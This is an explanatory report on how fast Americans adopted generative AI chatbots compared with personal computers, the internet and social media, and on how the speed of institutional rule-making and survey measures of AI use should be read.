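# The Speed of Consumer AI Adoption and the Response Time of Institutions

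## What is being compared, and how is each speed measured?

A consumer chatbot is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language and that anyone can use without going through an employer or a school. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a kind of software that learns to produce text from a large amount of existing text. People use chatbots to write letters, look up facts, draft computer code and get help with coursework, so schools, publishers and governments have had to decide what to allow. This report compares how fast people took up chatbots with how fast institutions made rules about them. The worry that institutions cannot keep up is an example of what Adam Thierer, writing in The Bridge (2018), calls the pacing problem, in which innovation outpaces law and regulation.

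### A product that costs almost nothing to try

OpenAI's launch post (2022) described ChatGPT as a model that "interacts in a conversational way". Users typed a question on a website, read the reply and could ask follow-up questions. The service was free during what the company called a research preview. Willison (2023) dates the launch to 30 November and says it was so quiet that many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Institutions outside the company had no more warning than those employees.

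Earlier technologies were harder to start using. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) point out in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that people had to buy expensive hardware to use a personal computer, and had to buy a modem and sign a contract with a service provider to use the internet. Generative AI is software that creates text, images, audio or video on request, and it includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT is free or cheap, requires no technical skill, and works on a phone or computer that its users already own.

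People can also start using chatbots without waiting for their employer. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) follows organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, a paid workspace that each organisation administers. Its data exclude personal accounts and record when organisations decided to adopt, which can be long after their staff began using the free version at work. Bick and colleagues think that low cost and a consumer focus may explain why individuals adopt AI before their firms do.

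Adoption is also weaker evidence that people value a technology when it costs little to try. Someone who saved up for a computer in the 1980s presumably expected a good deal from it, while someone who opened a free website may have been curious for ten minutes. Bick and colleagues similarly acknowledge that equal adoption of computers and generative AI at work need not mean equal benefits.

### The diffusion curve

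A diffusion curve shows the share of a population that uses a technology over time. It is usually S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The standard account comes from Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. Rogers sorted people by how soon they adopt something new into innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. According to Clarke's (1991) summary, people who adopt early tend to have more schooling, higher social status and more exposure to mass media than those who adopt later.

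*Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) gives two explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. One is that people differ in how much they stand to gain, and each person adopts once the gain exceeds the cost. As the cost falls, the few with the most to gain adopt first, the large middle group follows, and those with little to gain adopt last or never.

The other explanation, that people learn about the product from one another, works even if everyone has the same tastes. If each meeting between a user and a non-user has the same small chance of producing a new user, the number of new users per week is proportional to the number of users multiplied by the number of non-users. In a town of 100 people, that product is 5 × 95 = 475 when five people use the technology, 50 × 50 = 2,500 when half do, and 475 again when only five are left without it. Growth is therefore about five times as fast at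 the halfway point as near either end. The two mechanisms can operate together, and Hall notes that combining them reinforces the shape.

The saturation level is the adoption rate at which the curve flattens, and it can be below 100 per cent. Hall gives the example of electric motors in American factories, which levelled off at around 90 per cent of horsepower, presumably because other engines suited some specialised jobs better. Any figure for the saturation level is a guess while the curve is still climbing.

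Rogers's theory also has limits that matter for chatbots. Clarke considers it better at describing adoption than at explaining it, and weakest at predicting it, and suspects that parts of it are specific to North America in the 1950s and 1960s. Hall notes that Rogers implicitly assumed an innovation stays the same while it spreads, and that the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg objected that products improve as users gain experience with them. Chatbots fit Rosenberg's account better. OpenAI has since put a note above its launch post saying that ChatGPT has changed substantially, so people who adopted it in 2022 and in 2026 adopted rather different products under the same name.

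### What an adoption rate counts

An adoption rate is the share of a stated population that uses a technology. Readers cannot check a claim such as "forty per cent use AI" unless they know the population, the date and the kind of use.

The kind of use being measured causes the most confusion. For example, a survey that interviews 100 adults in an invented town on the same day might find that 60 have tried a chatbot at least once (ever-use), 45 say they use one now (current use) and 30 used one in the past seven days (weekly use). Fifteen people tried a chatbot and gave it up, and another fifteen consider themselves users but had no occasion to use one that week. The rates of 60, 45 and 30 per cent are all correct, although the highest is twice the lowest.

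The figure also depends on the population measured. Suppose 50 of the 100 adults have jobs, and 20 of those workers used a chatbot for work in the past week. Weekly use for work is then 40 per cent among workers and 20 per cent among all adults.

Ever-use, current use and weekly use would be closer together for an expensive product. Hall explains that people rarely abandon a new technology for an old one because they pay most of the cost upfront and cannot recover it by quitting. The exceptions are fads and practices that require mainly time and effort, which are easier to give up. A free chatbot looks more like these exceptions. Among a fixed group of people, ever-use can only rise, while current and weekly use can fall. Ever-use would therefore stay the same even after a wave of curiosity had passed.

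The measure of adoption therefore depends heavily on survey wording. Bick and colleagues first define generative AI for their respondents, name some products and ask whether people have heard of it. Those who have heard of it and have a job then see the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and a parallel question covers use outside work. Anyone who answers yes to either counts as a user. Both questions concern current use, and respondents decide for themselves what counts as "use". A follow-up question about the previous week measures weekly use. Bick and colleagues copied the wording from questions about computers that the US government's Current Population Survey introduced in 1984, so that answers four decades apart can be compared. The match is close but imperfect, because the older questions specified computers "at home", a phrase Bick and colleagues dropped because people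 carry phones around.

Some researchers use records of behaviour instead. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses household browsing data, which can distinguish occasional from regular use without relying on memory. However, the data track households rather than individuals and cover only websites opened on home computers. They miss use on phones and at the office, so the paper's figures are probably too low.

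Adoption rates also depend on what counts as using a chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) notes that people now encounter AI in summaries inside search engines and messaging apps too. A person who reads such a summary has used AI without choosing to. A rate that includes these readers partly measures the search company's decision to show summaries, so it does not belong on the same curve as a rate for people who chose to open a chatbot.

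### Where the clock starts

Measuring the speed of adoption requires a start date, usually the release of a technology's first mass-market product. Bick and colleagues use August 1981 for the personal computer (when IBM released its PC); April 1995 for the internet (when the American research network gave way to commercial traffic); and November 2022 for generative AI. Their shorter companion piece, the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), cites sales as a sign of a mass market. The IBM PC sold more than a million units, and ChatGPT was the first generative AI model that eventually sold a million subscriptions.

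Other start dates are defensible. Three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and starting there would add four years to the time computers took to spread. Bick and colleagues acknowledge this, and also disclose that they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. ChatGPT had forerunners too: OpenAI describes it as a sibling of an earlier model, InstructGPT, and mentions lessons from deploying GPT-3, an older language model. Starting with those models would make both the spread of chatbots and the response of institutions look slower, since both are measured from the same date.

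### Response time and its five stages

Response time is the time from ChatGPT's release, or another technology's start date, to a specified act by an institution. The act has to be specified because institutions seldom respond all at once. Their responses can be divided into five stages: a first statement or ban, non-binding guidance, adoption of a binding rule, the rule's entry into force, and its first enforcement.

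Guidance and binding rules differ in their legal effect on people. FSU Law's research guide *Administrative Law* makes a related distinction in American federal law between rules that create rights or duties and rules that only clarify existing law, which go through a lighter procedure. Soft law refers to guidelines, codes and standards that set expectations but that nobody can directly enforce. The law can also require a delay between a rule's adoption and the date it takes effect. According to the Office of the Federal Register, US federal rules generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, and agencies cannot enforce a rule they have not published.

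Consider an invented university. The last column gives the share of its students who were using a chatbot weekly at each date, also invented.

| Stage of response | What the university did | Date | Response time | Weekly use among students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement or ban | A dean emails students to forbid ChatGPT in coursework for now | 12 December 2022 | 12 days | 2% |
| Non-binding guidance | A working group publishes advice for teachers | 30 March 2023 | 4 months | 12% |
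| Binding rule adopted | The senate votes to amend the conduct code | 30 May 2024 | 18 months | 40% |
| Rule in force | The new code applies from the start of the academic year | 1 September 2024 | 21 months | 45% |
| Rule enforced | A panel penalises a student under the new code | 30 January 2025 | 26 months | 50% |

The university's press officer can truthfully say it took twelve days to respond, while a lawyer for the penalised student can truthfully say it took more than two years, because they are measuring different stages of the response. Any claim that an institution was fast or slow therefore needs to name the stage. Comparing one institution's first email with another's binding code doesn't show which was faster.

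The last column gives a second measure of lateness, adoption at response, which is the adoption rate already reached when the institution acted. Suppose that the same university had once taken 18 months to adopt a rule on pocket translators, and that 3 per cent of students carried one by then. The response time would be the same as for chatbots, but the translator rule would have come before most students had formed a habit, whereas the chatbot rule had to change what 40 per cent of them were already doing every week. Each month of delay raises adoption at response most in the steep middle of the diffusion curve, where the most new users are joining.

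Adoption at response is harder to obtain than a date. It requires a survey of the right population at about the right time, and the figure can be ambiguous because surveys may count different kinds of use. A university that never surveyed its own students has to use a national figure for adults, which may be far from the students' actual rate.

### Many small choices against one collective decision

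Even with good measurements, the two speeds describe different kinds of events. *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) describes diffusion as the result of a series of individual decisions, each weighing uncertain benefits against uncertain costs. One person's hesitation doesn't delay anyone else, and a person who regrets adopting a tool can stop using it. Rogers, in Clarke's summary, calls such choices optional and distinguishes them from collective decisions, which a group reaches by consensus, and authority decisions, which someone with power imposes. An institution's rule is a collective or authority decision. A few doubters on a committee can delay it for everyone, it binds those who voted against it, and reversing it takes another vote.

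Some of that slowness is deliberate. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how US federal agencies make rules. According to the Office of the Federal Register, it generally requires agencies to give notice of a proposed rule, let the public comment, and respond to the comments in the final rule. These steps are meant to ensure fairness and public participation. A regulator that skipped them would respond faster but quite possibly write a worse rule.

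The measurements also differ in form. Adoption rises gradually, while a rule takes effect on a particular date. Deciding which came first requires choosing a level of adoption and a stage of institutional response, and those choices can determine the answer. At the hypothetical university, the dean's email went out long before a tenth of students were using chatbots weekly, so the institution responded first if the email counts as its response. If the senate's vote counts instead, the institution responded more than a year after students reached that level.

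One way to compare like with like is to look at many institutions together. The share of universities with a binding rule on chatbots, plotted by month, is a diffusion curve like the one for students, so the two can be drawn on the same axes. This requires collecting the rules of a great many universities and applying one definition of "binding" to all of them.

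## Have chatbots spread faster than earlier consumer technologies?

Americans took up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, at least when adoption of each is measured from its first mass-market product. The lead over the computer is large and holds for any plausible start date, but the lead over the internet is smaller and can disappear if one start date is changed. Both comparisons count everyone who uses the technology at all, and most users of generative AI use it for only a small part of their working week.

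### The main study

The most careful comparison comes from Bick and colleagues, three economists in the United States, who first circulated their study as a working paper in September 2024 and published it in Management Science in 2026. They used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that has run several times a year since 2020. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, finds the respondents among about 15 million people who have signed up to answer surveys. This is an opt-in panel, unlike a probability panel, which recruits its members by random sampling. Bick and colleagues paid $6.90 for each completed survey, which took about ten minutes, and the respondent received 30 to 50 per cent of that amount.

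The survey copies the design of the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey from which the US government calculates the unemployment rate. It goes out in the same weeks and repeats many of the official questions word for word, in the same order. Bick and colleagues can therefore compare their respondents with the official sample and weight the answers to remove the differences they find. Managers, for example, made up too large a share of the online sample, so each manager's answers count for less.

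The match also extends to questions about technology. The government asked Americans about computers in six separate years between 1984 and 2003, and about the internet in four years between 2001 and 2009. There are no official survey answers for the internet's first six years, so Bick and colleagues use estimates from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which bases them on subscriber numbers reported by regulators and service providers. The early internet figures therefore come from a different kind of evidence than the rest, and they cover people of all ages, including children and pensioners. The two internet series agree closely where they overlap, but that is only from 2001.

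In August 2024, 39.4 per cent of respondents said they used generative AI, and 32.0 per cent had used it in the previous week. Bick and colleagues compare the 39.4 per cent with 20 per cent for the internet two years after its start date and 20 per cent for personal computers after three years, the earliest point for which official figures exist. They round the interval for AI up from about 21 months to two years and the interval for computers down from 38 months to three years, which slightly understates AI's lead.

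The same curves can also be compared by how long each technology took to reach a given level of adoption. Bick and colleagues find that generative AI took about two years to reach roughly 40 per cent of the population, the internet about five and the personal computer about twelve.

### At work the lead was small

Nearly all of AI's early lead over the computer came from use outside work. Bick and colleagues pooled their August and November 2024 surveys, which together had more than 10,000 respondents, and found that 27 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25 per cent who used a computer for theirs in 1984. Outside work, the rates were 34 per cent for AI and 5 per cent for computers. The official survey questions about internet use did not separate work from home, so the same comparison is not possible for the internet.

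The rates at work were similar, but the costs differed. In 1984 employers usually bought the computers and decided who used them. Getting computers to a quarter of the workforce took a great deal of corporate spending, and was arguably the more impressive achievement.

Early adopters of the two technologies were similar, though, which supports comparing AI with the computer. In both cases around 40 per cent of workers with a university degree had adopted the technology, against about 20 per cent of those without one. Occupations that took up computers early also tended to take up AI early (the correlation across occupation groups is 0.66). The exception is that men led in 2024, whereas women had led in 1984, by 30 per cent to 22, because so many of them worked as secretaries and in other office jobs where computers arrived first.

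### Where the series stands now

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a quarterly series based on Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, tracks the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who currently use generative AI. The share was 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, revised up from an original estimate of 39.4 per cent. It passed half in the second quarter of 2025, at 51.9 per cent, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. A year later it had reached 61.8 per cent, an average rise of about two and a half percentage points a quarter since the series began.

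Generative AI use is still more common outside work than for work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) reports that 54.8 per cent of working-age adults used it outside work in the second quarter of 2026. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 per cent of people with jobs used it for work in May 2026, up from 40.7 per cent in November 2025.

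Adoption was slightly lower in a newer wave. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, puts it at 60.8 per cent overall and 40.5 per cent among workers for August 2026. The tracker combines nine surveys with a little over 40,000 respondents, or around 4,500 each. With samples of that size, the overall figure could move by two points between waves by chance, so the overall drop of one point means little. The drop of nearly five points among workers is harder to attribute to chance. Holidays or a change in who answered might explain some of it, or some workers may have stopped using generative AI, but one wave isn't enough to tell.

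Other surveys are also inconclusive. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that a survey by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows use at work falling, while one by the polling company Gallup shows it still rising.

The later waves change the comparison with computers at work. Computers spread slowly through offices after 1984, and Harvard University now calculates that generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time computers took. That calculation fits the May figure better than the August one. Even so, the finding that AI spread only about as fast as computers at work applies to the first two or three years, and AI has spread faster since.

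### Moving the start date

These comparisons all depend on the chosen start date. Generative AI as a product could be dated from June 2020, when OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to a limited group of outside users. Counting from then, adoption among Americans took about six years to reach 61.8 per cent. Internet adoption was near 60 per cent about six years after April 1995, so with these start dates AI did not reach that level faster than the internet.

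The table shows how much each choice matters. The times are approximate. The internet has two figures at 60 per cent because the official survey already shows about that level in year six, while the telecommunication union's estimates reach it in year seven.

| Technology | Clock starts at | Time to about 40% | Time to about 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | under 2 years | 3½ years |
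| Generative AI | GPT-3, June 2020 | 4 years | 6 years |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, April 1995 | 5 years | 6 to 7 years |
| Internet | Mosaic web browser, 1993 | 7 years | 8 to 9 years |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | 12 years | between 12 and 20 years |
| Personal computer | Apple II and rivals, 1977 | 16 years | between 16 and 24 years |

The computer trails AI by years in every row of the table. Only the comparison with the internet is fragile, but AI still reached the 40 per cent mark about a year earlier when timed from GPT-3.

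ChatGPT's release is still the better start date. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a programming interface, which let software developers build the model into their own products, but applicants had to join a waiting list until November 2021. A diffusion curve describes people choosing whether to adopt a technology, and for most of this period the typical American did not have that choice. Some people did use GPT-3 indirectly, through writing tools that other companies built on it, so it is not entirely clear when public access began. But those tools reached far fewer people than ChatGPT, and few people outside the technology industry knew that they used GPT-3.

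A comparison that times AI adoption from a restricted forerunner such as GPT-3 should time the internet from one too. Before April 1995, the internet's main American backbone was a government-funded research network that restricted commercial traffic, and most of its users were at universities and laboratories. Starting from Mosaic, the 1993 browser that made the web usable for people without technical training, adds two years to the internet's time. Starting from the first research networks of the late 1960s adds more than 25. With either starting point, AI again spread faster than the internet.

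A subtler problem affects all three technologies. The start dates for ChatGPT and the IBM PC are based partly on later sales, which nobody could have known at the time. Choosing start dates this way leaves out the slow early part of the S-curve, when a technology has few users and might still fail, so every technology looks faster than it seemed at the time. This distorts the ranking less, provided the same rule applies to each technology, although it exaggerates the speed of one that was obscure for a long time more than that of one that was popular from the start.

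### A hundred million users in two months

The best-known claim about ChatGPT's speed is that it reached 100 million users in two months. It comes from a research note that analysts at the Swiss bank UBS wrote for investors in early February 2023. They estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January, and said that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years.

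The number was an outside estimate by UBS, based on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Similarweb put ChatGPT's average audience that January at about 13 million visitors a day. Another figure for the same early period is 123 million monthly users, and the gap between it and UBS's estimate gives some idea of how rough such estimates are. Traffic data can also overstate use. A person who uses a phone and a laptop can be counted as two visitors, and someone who used ChatGPT only once, on New Year's Day, was counted as an active user for the whole month.

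Comparing raw numbers of users also favors the newer product. About two billion people were online when Instagram launched in October 2010, and more than five billion when ChatGPT did. Instagram ran only on iPhones for its first year and a half, so most smartphone owners could not join, while ChatGPT opened as a website that worked on almost any device. A comparison of adoption rates would divide each app's users by the number of people able to use it, which UBS's comparison does not do.

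Threads soon broke the record. Meta, the company that owns Instagram, launched the text-based social network in July 2023, and it passed 100 million sign-ups in five days. Instagram users could join with their existing accounts. Few people would consider Threads a more important invention than the telephone or Instagram, so the speed of sign-ups is a poor measure of a technology's importance.

### Riding on earlier technologies

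Chatbots, like Threads, spread over devices and networks that people had already paid for, though Threads is a more extreme case. The personal computer did not have this advantage, and the internet had it only in part.

Before electricity could spread, someone had to build power stations and run wires to each house. Thomas Edison's first American power station opened in Manhattan in 1882. According to the *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), published by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, it took about three decades to connect 10 per cent of American households to a grid and about four to connect a third. By contrast, almost everyone who wanted to use a chatbot when ChatGPT was released in 2022 could start immediately, because they already had internet access. Bick and colleagues cite a government survey from that year in which 96.8 per cent of Americans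 aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access.

ChatGPT therefore spread quickly partly because it relies on technologies that were already in place. Adoption by forty per cent of adults is real whatever made it fast, and schools have to deal with it either way. But this reliance makes the speed weaker evidence of importance. It also suggests that a fairer test of whether chatbots are unusual would compare them with another free service that runs on existing devices.

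Social media is the closest comparison. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 5 per cent of US adults used at least one social media site in 2005 and about half did by 2011. Generative AI reached half of working-age adults about two and a half years after its launch. Pew's figures include people over 64, who adopt late, and many Americans in 2005 still had slow connections and no smartphone. These differences probably explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, so chatbots do seem to have spread quickly even compared with similar technologies.

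Adoption looks much lower when measured by payment. In the 1980s, counting home computer users was close to counting households that had paid for one. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses card records covering 174 million consumers, finds that only about 2.9 per cent of US consumers were paying for a major generative AI service in April 2026. Nearly all of them were on basic plans costing $30 a month or less. The large providers keep between 20 and 45 per cent of their paying customers from one year to the next, less than many other subscription businesses. Payment understates adoption because it leaves out people whose employer pays and people for whom the free version is good enough, just as it would understate the spread of web search.

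### Wide use and deep use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known objection to the headline comparison in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that powerful technologies take decades to change the economy, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they see much benefit. In their view, a count of users shows how many people have tried a tool, not how far this slower process has gone. They point out that the Bick study's figure of 40 per cent corresponded to only a small share of working hours. Because the comparison with computers ignores hours of use and the price of a computer, they think generative AI may have spread more slowly than computers did.

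Bick and colleagues estimated in September 2024 that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all US work hours. The range is wide because respondents chose from broad categories instead of reporting exact times. In a later, more detailed version of the calculation, Bick and colleagues give the example of someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used AI on several days but not all, for between 15 minutes and an hour on each of those days. This person used AI for at least half an hour (15 minutes on two days), or 1.3 per cent of their work hours, and at most four hours (an hour on four days), or 10 per cent.

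They made the same calculation for every worker who had used AI in the previous week and found that AI assisted between 6.0 and 24.9 per cent of those workers' hours. These workers made up 21.7 per cent of the workforce in November 2024. With everyone else counted as zero, the average across all workers is between 1.3 and 5.4 per cent.

The share of work hours spent using AI is low partly because it includes the hours of people who do not use it. Harvard University estimates that AI use took up 5.3 per cent of all work hours in August 2026, when 40.5 per cent of workers used AI for their jobs. If users and non-users work similar hours, the average user spends about 13 per cent of working time with AI, or roughly five hours of a 40-hour week, which is more than occasional use but hardly a transformed job.

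"Shallow" can also mean that few workers in the same job use AI, regardless of how many hours they use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because, within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers have adopted AI. The researchers showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to a government database, and asked which they performed and which of those they regularly did with AI's help. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

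The St. Louis Fed published a summary of the findings in September 2026, which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, reprinted. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but that at least half use it in only 40 per cent of occupations. Adoption is much lower for single tasks, fewer than 3 per cent of which have a rate above one half. The highest rate is 61.3 per cent, for reading documents for technical information. Across occupations, use at work ranges from 5.3 per cent among animal caretakers to 87.3 per cent among computer and information research scientists, though individual scientists use AI for different parts of the job.

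*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, finds that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It finds only small effects on productivity and employment so far.

### Is use getting deeper?

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that deeper use comes later, as people learn what the tools are good for. Some evidence supports this. According to Equitable Growth, workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference between heavy and light users. The researchers think that learning to use AI takes effort, and that people who have made that effort for one purpose then find others. The pattern could also have a simpler explanation, that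 enthusiasts started earlier and would have used AI heavily anyway.

Frequency of use has changed less than the number of users. In late 2024, about 82 per cent of the users in Bick and colleagues' survey had used generative AI in the previous week, and about 23 per cent had used it every day. By 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90 per cent of users used it weekly, but only about a quarter used it daily. The high weekly shares suggest that the adoption figures don't mostly reflect passing curiosity, though the typical user in 2026 still opens a chatbot just a few times a week.

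A separate poll suggests a much sharper change. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. The share of US adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August. Over part of the same period, the share of work hours that involved AI fell, from 6.3 per cent in May to 5.3 per cent in August. Both findings could be right if the growth was mostly in private use. Both changes should be treated with caution until later surveys repeat them.

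Over the longer period since late 2024, AI's share of working time has very probably grown, because many more people now use it at work, but the surveys can't show by how much. The 6.3 per cent for May 2026 is above the range that Bick and colleagues first calculated for November 2024. But they widened that range to between 1 and 7 per cent when they revised the paper in October 2025, and the 2026 figures fall inside it.

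Nobody can check whether people use AI less intensively than they used computers when those were equally new, because in 1984 the government asked people whether they used a computer but not how often or for how long. A secretary who typed on one all day and a manager who looked up a figure once a month would both have answered yes. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that people spent more hours on computers, since word processing and data entry filled entire working days.

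Whether to measure adoption by users or by hours of use depends on the purpose. Economists who want to predict productivity need to know the hours, and the number of users is a poor guide for them. For a school, the number of users may be the better measure. A student who uses a chatbot only twice a term, each time to write an essay that decides the grade, adds very little to the hours, but the teacher still needs a rule about chatbot use.

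### Two centuries of shorter waits

The ranking of the three technologies also fits a much older pattern. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over roughly the last two centuries. It estimates each technology's adoption lag, the time between its invention and its adoption in a given country. The average lag was 45 years, with wide variation, and newer technologies had shorter lags. From this history alone, one would expect a new technology to spread faster than the internet did, so the speed of chatbots is weak evidence that they are a new kind of thing.

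The two studies measure different intervals, however. Comin and Hobijn start at invention and follow a technology across the world, whereas Bick and colleagues start at the first mass-market product and follow it in one rich country, the United States. Only the first approach includes the years when chatbots were confined to laboratories. Comin and Hobijn's result therefore can't be used to determine whether Americans have adopted AI faster than the trend would predict or in line with it.

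In later work, Comin and the economist Martí Mestieri found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries have converged, so new technologies now reach poor countries not much later than rich ones. But over the same two centuries, countries have diverged in how intensively they use a technology once it arrives. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries to that divergence.

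## How reliable are the figures on AI use?

Most of the evidence that chatbots spread quickly comes from one online survey, the Real-Time Population Survey run by Bick and colleagues. Other surveys from early 2026 gave different rates, and some seem to contradict each other. For example, one found more people using AI in a single week than another found using chatbots at all. Differences in the populations surveyed explain part of the disagreement, and differences in question wording explain more of it. The rest is unexplained.

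### Four estimates from early 2026

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 49 per cent of US adults said they "ever use" an AI chatbot. In the same month, Edison Research at SSRS (2026), a market research group, found that 52 per cent had used at least one major AI platform in the past week. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) describes a poll by Epoch AI and Ipsos, which found that 50 per cent had used AI in the past week. The Real-Time Population Survey found the highest rate of the four.

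| Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Population | What it counts | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February, 5,119 people | All US adults | Current use of chatbots | 49% |
| Edison Research at SSRS | 5–9 February, 991 people | All US adults | Weekly use of a major AI platform | 52% |
| Ipsos | 3–6 March, 2,021 people | All US adults | Weekly use of an AI service | 50% |
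| Bick and colleagues | First quarter, about 5,000 people | US adults aged 18–64 | Current use of generative AI | 57.9% |

Age accounts for most of the gap between the first and last rows. *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on its survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots. People of that age make up about 23 per cent of American adults, so the quarter who do use chatbots account for about 6 of Pew's 49 percentage points. The other 43 points come from the 77 per cent of adults who are under 65. That implies a rate of 56 per cent for the younger group (43 divided by 77), about two points below the 57.9 per cent in the Real-Time Population Survey. Sampling error could produce a difference that small. So could the difference between asking about chatbots and asking about generative AI, which also includes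 image generators and other tools.

The SSRS figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Weekly users are a subset of current users, so their share should be lower. When Pew asked users how often they use chatbots, 34 per cent of all adults said at least several times a week and 15 per cent said less often, so weekly use in its sample must lie between 34 and 49 per cent. The Real-Time Population Survey suggests weekly use of about 45 per cent among all adults, if nine in ten users use AI weekly and older people use it at the rate Pew found. SSRS's 52 per cent and Ipsos's 50 per cent are above both Pew's range and this estimate. With samples of this size, chance could explain a gap of three or four points but probably not seven.

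By May the gap had grown. Edison Research at SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put weekly use at 65 per cent of adults, up 13 points in three months. The Real-Time Population Survey's figure rose by only 4 points between the first and second quarters, to 61.8 per cent. PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, reports a 3.6-point margin of error for SSRS's May survey. The margin on the change between two such surveys is about 5 points, so chance can't explain the 13-point rise.

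### Did people use Gemini or read a search result?

SSRS asks about seven products by name, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Naming products reminds people of ones they might otherwise leave out and gives each respondent several chances to say yes. According to PPC Land, SSRS added Meta AI, the chatbot built into Facebook and WhatsApp, to the list on 10 March, and 14 per cent of adults reported using it weekly by May. People who used only Meta AI were therefore counted as non-users in February and as users in May. This can't explain all of the rise in reported use, because weekly use of ChatGPT, which was on both lists, rose from 36 to 43 per cent.

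The figures for Gemini look more suspicious. Pew also asked about named products, and SSRS's weekly rates for February are mostly lower than Pew's rates of current use, as they should be, since not every current user uses a product weekly: 36 against 44 per cent for ChatGPT, 14 against 17 for Copilot, 4 against 6 for Claude and 7 against 8 for Grok. But for Gemini, SSRS's weekly rate is 25 per cent and Pew's rate of current use is 24. By May, SSRS's weekly rate for Gemini had risen to 38 per cent, the largest rise of any product.

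Google also places AI-written summaries above its search results. In the Ipsos poll, 47 per cent of Gemini users said they see these summaries. Someone who read one could reasonably tell an interviewer that they had used Gemini that week, and tell Pew that they don't use chatbots. This would also help explain why SSRS found in May that 51 per cent of people aged 55 and over used AI weekly, when Pew had found in February that most people over 50 never used a chatbot. This explanation is still a guess, and testing it would take a follow-up question about where people had come across Gemini.

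### How often is "daily"?

The surveys differ more on how often people use chatbots than on how many people use them. In Pew Research Center's survey, 24 per cent of adults said they used one about once a day or more. In the Ipsos poll less than two weeks later, 8 per cent said they had used AI nearly every day.

Pew asked people "about how often" they use a chatbot, so their answers are general impressions of their habits. Ipsos reports days of use within one particular week, which leaves less room for impressions. The Real-Time Population Survey also asks about the previous week, and its estimate of daily use falls between the other two. About a quarter of the AI users in that survey, or roughly 14 per cent of working-age adults, use AI every day. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, but none of them is reliable enough to support strong conclusions.

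### When the question changes

Pew reworded its question about chatbot use between 2024 and 2026. In August 2024 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, but only asked those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Of all adults, 33 per cent said yes, and 28 per cent were not asked because they had heard nothing about chatbots. In 2026 Pew asked everyone whether they "ever use" one, and 49 per cent said yes. The rise from 33 to 49 per cent therefore compares people who had ever used a chatbot with people who currently use one.

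Pew's figures for ChatGPT have the same break. The share of adults who had ever used it rose from 18 per cent in July 2023 to 23 per cent in early 2024 and 34 per cent in early 2025. The next figure, 44 per cent in February 2026, counts only current users. It leaves out people who had tried ChatGPT and given it up, which by itself would make the ten-point rise in the final year too small. Pew also put the 2026 question to everyone, which probably raised the figure, because some people who say they have not heard of a product do use it.

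A change to the wording of a Census Bureau question had a larger effect. The bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks American firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Until October 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and from November about AI used in "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the measured adoption rate rising from about 10 to 17 per cent at the switch. Firms that used AI only for marketing or bookkeeping had correctly answered no to the old question. Several early papers had taken the low figures as evidence that businesses were slow to adopt AI, but the St. Louis Fed paper argues that most of the apparent gap between workers' and firms' adoption was not real.

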